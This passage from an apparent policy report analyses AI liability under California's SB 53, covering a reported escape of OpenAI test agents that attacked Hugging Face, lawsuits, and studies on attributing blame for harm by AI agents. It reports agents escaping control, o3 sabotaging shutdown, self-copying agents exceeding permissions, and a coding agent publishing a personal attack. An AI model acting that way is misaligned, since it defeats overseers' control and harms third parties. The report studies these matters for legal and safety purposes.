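In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either.

State attorneys general began inquiries without needing a report under SB 53. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded an account of the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation by early September. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney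 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

That investigation led to the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. It alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

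An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Because other labs had the same problem, OpenAI may find it easier to argue that it was no more careless than they were, but such an attack also looks more foreseeable.

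The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. If the court agrees, its decision won't bind a judge who later interprets "foreseeable" in SB 53. But a developer whose agents escape from a similar test and do more than $1 billion of damage would find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

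## Research on divided responsibility and proposals to change the laws

About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and all of them ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI was answerable for all of them, so nobody had to decide whether they counted as 1,200 AIs, two or one. When agents run on several companies' models, how they are counted can affect who is responsible.

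### What counts as one AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to test nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the agent that approved the connection.

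The paper distinguishes two problems, thin and thick identification. Thin identification means tying each AI action to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identification means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the AI itself, for example by taking its money. The paper argues that the law needs both, because even a careful owner often can't predict or monitor everything an agent does.

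Penalties work only if they reach the right target. If Betty steals and her twin sister Anna always gets the blame, punishing Anna won't deter Betty unless Betty cares about Anna. If both twins are happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. One paper concludes that the law should count AIs by their goals, so a hundred copies of a model might count as one agent or as a hundred.

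The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. The paper suggests that some models treat the survival of their copies as their own survival. But o3 resisted less when the researchers asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", and a goal that depends so much on wording is a weak basis for telling one AI from another.

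Arbel and his co-authors also criticize SB 53 because it requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade control but has no rule for attributing the evasion when a system includes millions of copies or creates its own subagents. The lack of a rule matters less for reporting than they suggest, because the model's developer has the duty to report however many copies took part. It could matter more for the "single incident" rule. If 400 copies of a model commit 400 thefts in pursuit of one goal, the attorney general could argue that one agent committed them all in a single incident. That argument would be much weaker if each copy worked for a different customer.

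One proposed remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to be publicly known. The law would recognize an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The owners would give that certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents.

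The certificate provides thin identification because it can be traced to the owner. For thick identification, the proposal relies on competition. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a manager has good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would waste their resources and fail. The survivors would behave like single agents, and the threat of paying damages would deter them.

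The A-corp helps less when two developers' models each supply a needed part of an attack. In the earlier bacterium case, terrorists needed Company A's model to produce the weapon and Company B's to release it. If they had used both models through an A-corp that also bought the equipment, the police could have used the certificate on the purchase to find the A-corp's owner. But the A-corp would be a single legal actor whichever companies' models it used, and its certificate wouldn't show what each model had contributed. Under SB 53, Companies A and B would still have to decide that for themselves.

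If the models only gave written advice, there might be no certified transaction to trace. Terrorists would also have little reason to register an A-corp. The paper acknowledges that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discusses making A-corps compulsory, with enforcement at points such as access to computing power.

The idea suits the hospital case better, because the contractor could have run both agents through one A-corp, which the patients could then sue. But if the A-corp held only $200,000, it couldn't compensate 60 patients, and the risk of losing that money would be a weak deterrent against an attack that does $50 million of damage.

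### Finding the step where things went wrong

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* starts from the relationship between a person and an agent, so it doesn't depend on counting agents. A person may use an AI as a simple tool or work with it toward a goal, or the agent may drift toward a goal that nobody gave it. One incident can involve more than one of these relationships. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after a project rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. On Yao's account, the operator and the agent were cooperating at first, but the agent began to drift when it wrote the attack.

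Yao would have courts examine the harmful step by asking four things of the agent's log:

- Had a person set a goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation?

If the agent used an unauthorized method to pursue an authorized goal, Yao would treat it like an independent contractor. The user would generally not be liable for methods he didn't control, and responsibility would tend to fall on whoever let the agent use its tools so freely. If the agent pursued a new goal, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons his work for a personal errand. The user would not be liable at all, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

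The terrorists in the bacterium case fit neither pattern, because they wanted the deaths and the logs would show both models working toward the goal they had set. The paper's discussion of an existing rule about people who act together is more useful. Under that rule, a person can be liable for someone else's wrong if he shares a common plan with them, knowingly gives substantial help, or gives substantial help while breaching a duty of his own.

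Companies A and B had no common plan and didn't know about the attack. But if each carelessly released a model without adequate safeguards, each might have given substantial help while breaching its own duty. Both could then be liable, and a court wouldn't have to decide which contributed more. The parties could still dispute what counts as "substantial," just as they could dispute what "materially" means in the statutes.

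The log questions work better for the hospital case. Company A's agent found a flaw, as the contractor wanted. Company B's agent wrote a program to exploit it, which might also have been part of the test. The remote-administration tool then copied the program to machines far outside the test's limits, and nobody had confirmed that step. Under Yao's approach, responsibility therefore falls first on whoever let the tool act without confirmation. This is more precise than the statutes, but it could assign too little responsibility to Company B if its model should never have written such a dangerous program.

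To avoid negligence under Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, companies would have to:

- make agents ask for confirmation before high-risk actions
- show users how uncertain an agent's advice is and where it came from
- check regularly that an agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- keep logs that nobody can secretly alter

If a company's logs were missing or unreliable, a court could presume that the logs would have counted against the company. SB 1047 would also have required developers to make harm traceable to their models, but it did not include this presumption.

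If two companies were involved and A kept complete records while B kept none, the presumption could lead a court to blame B for a step that A's agent had caused. The rule would still give both companies a strong reason to keep good records. Yao concedes that the evidence will get more complicated when agents delegate work to one another.

According to Yao, California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defense. Company B therefore couldn't escape liability merely by saying that its agent had acted on its own. Company A could apparently still argue that B's agent was to blame.

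### How mock jurors divide the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to judge accidents involving generative AI. Each person considered two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

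Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them started with the same division of fault in the manuscript case but ended with different divisions.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI included | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
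| Another participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Suppose the victim lost $1 million and the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault. The participant who gave the AI's whole share to the deployer would award $900,000. The one who raised the victim's share to 25% would award $750,000 on the same facts.

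Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". If the deployer should have absorbed all of the AI's share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had assigned the AI some fault. That measure includes people who simply scaled up everyone else's share, such as the participant who ended with 12%, 47% and 41%. When the researchers adjusted for this, they found leakage in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The lower figure seems the better measure of how often people changed their minds, but victims would lose money whether people changed their minds or only scaled up the shares.

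In the last round, the participants learned how the law calculates damages from shares of fault, and a calculator showed the damages that would result from their verdicts. Under one rule with a sharp threshold, a victim with half the fault gets nothing, and one participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before. Only 10 of 258 judgments under rules with thresholds crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned rules without them.

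The researchers propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, so that a victim could collect the whole award from any one of them. California already has this rule for economic losses. In the earlier example of a patient with $3 million in losses, the proposal would raise the most Company A could owe in California from $1.4 million to $3 million.

One objection is that jurors might find a rich company slightly at fault just so the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues think their results make this unlikely. The results are encouraging but not very precise. For the version of the rule that applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault, the estimated shift in the victim's favor was 6.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 14.9. The proposal also wouldn't help when the AI's share of the fault shifts only to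 the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. The researchers accept that the proposal could be costly for small AI companies.

The study is less informative about how jurors would divide fault between two developers. It treats the developer and the deployer as one company because they can settle their shares by contract, but Companies A and B may never have dealt with each other. The proposed rule would make the division of fault matter less, because patients in the hospital case could collect from either company if both had been careless. The rule might not apply to the bacterium attack, since the proposal covers only unintentional harm.

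### Which part of an AI seems to cause harm

In five studies for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacks bank accounts. The first study had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

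| What the user asked for | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| Make money, with no method given | 51 | 80 |
| Make money by hacking, with the AI split in two | 89 | 52 for the language model, 57 for the tool that acts |
| Make money, with no method given and the AI split in two | 25 | 69 for the language model, 78 for the tool that acts |

Participants blamed whoever had chosen to break the law. When the user had named no method, they also rated him as much less of a cause if the researchers described the AI as two parts, even though his request was the same. This description made little difference when he had ordered the hacking. A developer whose agent had chosen an illegal method might exploit the effect at trial by describing the agent as a long chain of separate components and companies, so that each one seems less important.

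In the version where the user named no method, the tool that carried out the hacking got a higher rating than the language model that planned it. In the hospital case, jurors might likewise see B's attack program as more of a cause than A's discovery of the flaw, although the attack needed both. The experiment doesn't show whether they would, because it didn't describe the two parts as different companies' products.

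Another of the studies added a developer. When the user ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored tests showing that its AI could attack banks, the developer scored 78, not significantly lower than the user's score. When the user named no method and the developer had skipped the tests, the developer scored about 82 and the AI scored 73. The terrorists in the bacterium case would probably get most of the blame, but these results suggest that people would still see a careless developer as an important cause.

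Participants in the two papers' experiments were not asked whether a model had "materially contributed" to a disaster. They judged short stories working alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to argue with. Their answers give some idea of what a jury might find intuitive in an ordinary lawsuit, but they are a poor guide to what California's emergency office would decide about a missing report, since its staff would start from the statute and the developer's records. Even in a lawsuit, a judge would tell jurors that a cause needs only to be more than remote or trivial, so a company could receive a fairly low rating and still be liable.

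### Proposals to report incidents earlier

Since July 2026, most proposals to change the frontier AI acts have been about getting information before a disaster. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report the theft of a model or loss of control over one, even if nobody is hurt. They also suggest reporting anything unexpected, signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures. They would keep the narrower categories for more demanding disclosures. A company filing a simpler report wouldn't have to decide whether its model had materially contributed to any harm, or whether the harm had reached 50 victims or $1 billion.

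Arnold and Llerena's proposal could help a great deal when two companies each know only part of what happened. In the earlier example, a customer got instructions for a toxin from Company A's model and then turned to Company B's. SB 53 did not require A to report anything when it closed his account. Under the proposal, A might have to report that its safeguards had failed, and the state could then warn B. Each company would still report on its own models, so someone in government would have to notice the connection.

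They also want more information about models that companies use internally, and they want agencies to have the power to investigate serious incidents. An investigator who could demand records from both A and B might establish facts that neither could establish alone. They criticize state laws that limit agencies' sharing of what they learn, because the information is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it.

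A critic could object that a state office would soon be reading hundreds of reports about trivial failures. California's emergency office has said that SB 53 doesn't aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting companies report most events periodically, and by requiring only a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with stopping an incident. They would also let agencies make rules about what to report, so that an agency could drop a type of event once it was well understood. This narrow power wouldn't obviously let an agency redefine "materially contribute".

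*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, focuses on making SB 53 work. It describes the act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while allowing the government to check their claims. The report argues that California needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One author has since joined the state's emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.

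None of these aims requires a new causal test. Getting enough information about serious incidents might well require lowering the harm threshold, since the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the current one. Better evaluation could include testing models together.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument supports building on the three acts but gives no particular reason to change their causal wording, threshold or focus on individual models.

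Supporters of stronger laws can answer that OpenAI had a published framework and still missed warnings for weeks before its agents escaped. Bailey's point is persuasive against detailed technical rules, which might be out of date within a year, but less so against requiring earlier incident reports, because a duty to report surprising events doesn't require legislators to predict them.

### California's proposed standards and shutdown power

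Governor Newsom has moved beyond transparency. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

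- have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting
- let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency
- let it cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input

The announcement could affect joint harm most by changing who is covered. It doesn't propose a new causal test or victim threshold. SB 53 doesn't apply to an agent system in which no single model is large enough to be a frontier model, but standards for all AI companies could apply to one. Legislators would still have to decide whether to require tests of the whole system or only of each model.

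SB 813, which Newsom signed this year, may make such tests easier to arrange. It creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of "AI systems and models". A system can include several models, so one of these organizations could test A's and B's models together. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

To use the shutdown power in an emergency, the state would need to know how the models work together more than which one had contributed most. If an attack needs both A's model and B's, shutting down either would stop it. If either model alone would be enough for the attack, the state would have to shut down both. In the earlier example of an attack with three steps, removing one of the three models would cut the chance of success from 0.729 to 0.081. The state might reasonably shut down the model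 that the fewest hospitals and businesses depend on, even if another had done more of the harm. The power would do little against an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Bailey's argument applies most strongly to the baseline standards, because the state would have to keep revising them. Newsom answers that leaving safety to the companies amounts to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The main difficulty may be writing standards general enough to last and specific enough to enforce.

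The recommendations are not yet a bill, and any bill to amend SB 53 would have to start in the legislature's new session, which opens on December 7, 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

### The yearly review of definitions

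SB 53 itself requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year to keep up with technology. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The enacted version lets the department only advise, and the legislature has to make any change.

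The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the thresholds might need updating because better training methods could produce more dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

"Catastrophic risk" is not on the department's list, so the act doesn't require the department's yearly review to cover whether "materially contribute" is clear enough, whether 50 victims is the right number, or whether "a single incident" should include a series of related attacks. The department could presumably comment on these questions anyway.

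A new definition of "frontier model" would still change what counts as a catastrophic risk, because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to frontier models. Suppose the legislature lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations for both models and developers. The three models in the earlier system, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would become frontier models, and all three developers might have to report the system's attack on the power grid. A system of four models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations each would remain outside the law, although the total would be 1.6 × 10^26.

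The department could recommend counting models together when they work as one system. That would be hard to reconcile with SB 53's instruction that the department aim for definitions that let companies determine early, if possible before training, whether the law covers them. A developer can't know at that stage which other models its customers will use. New York and Illinois have written the threshold into their acts, so if only California lowered it, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model in California but not in the other two states.
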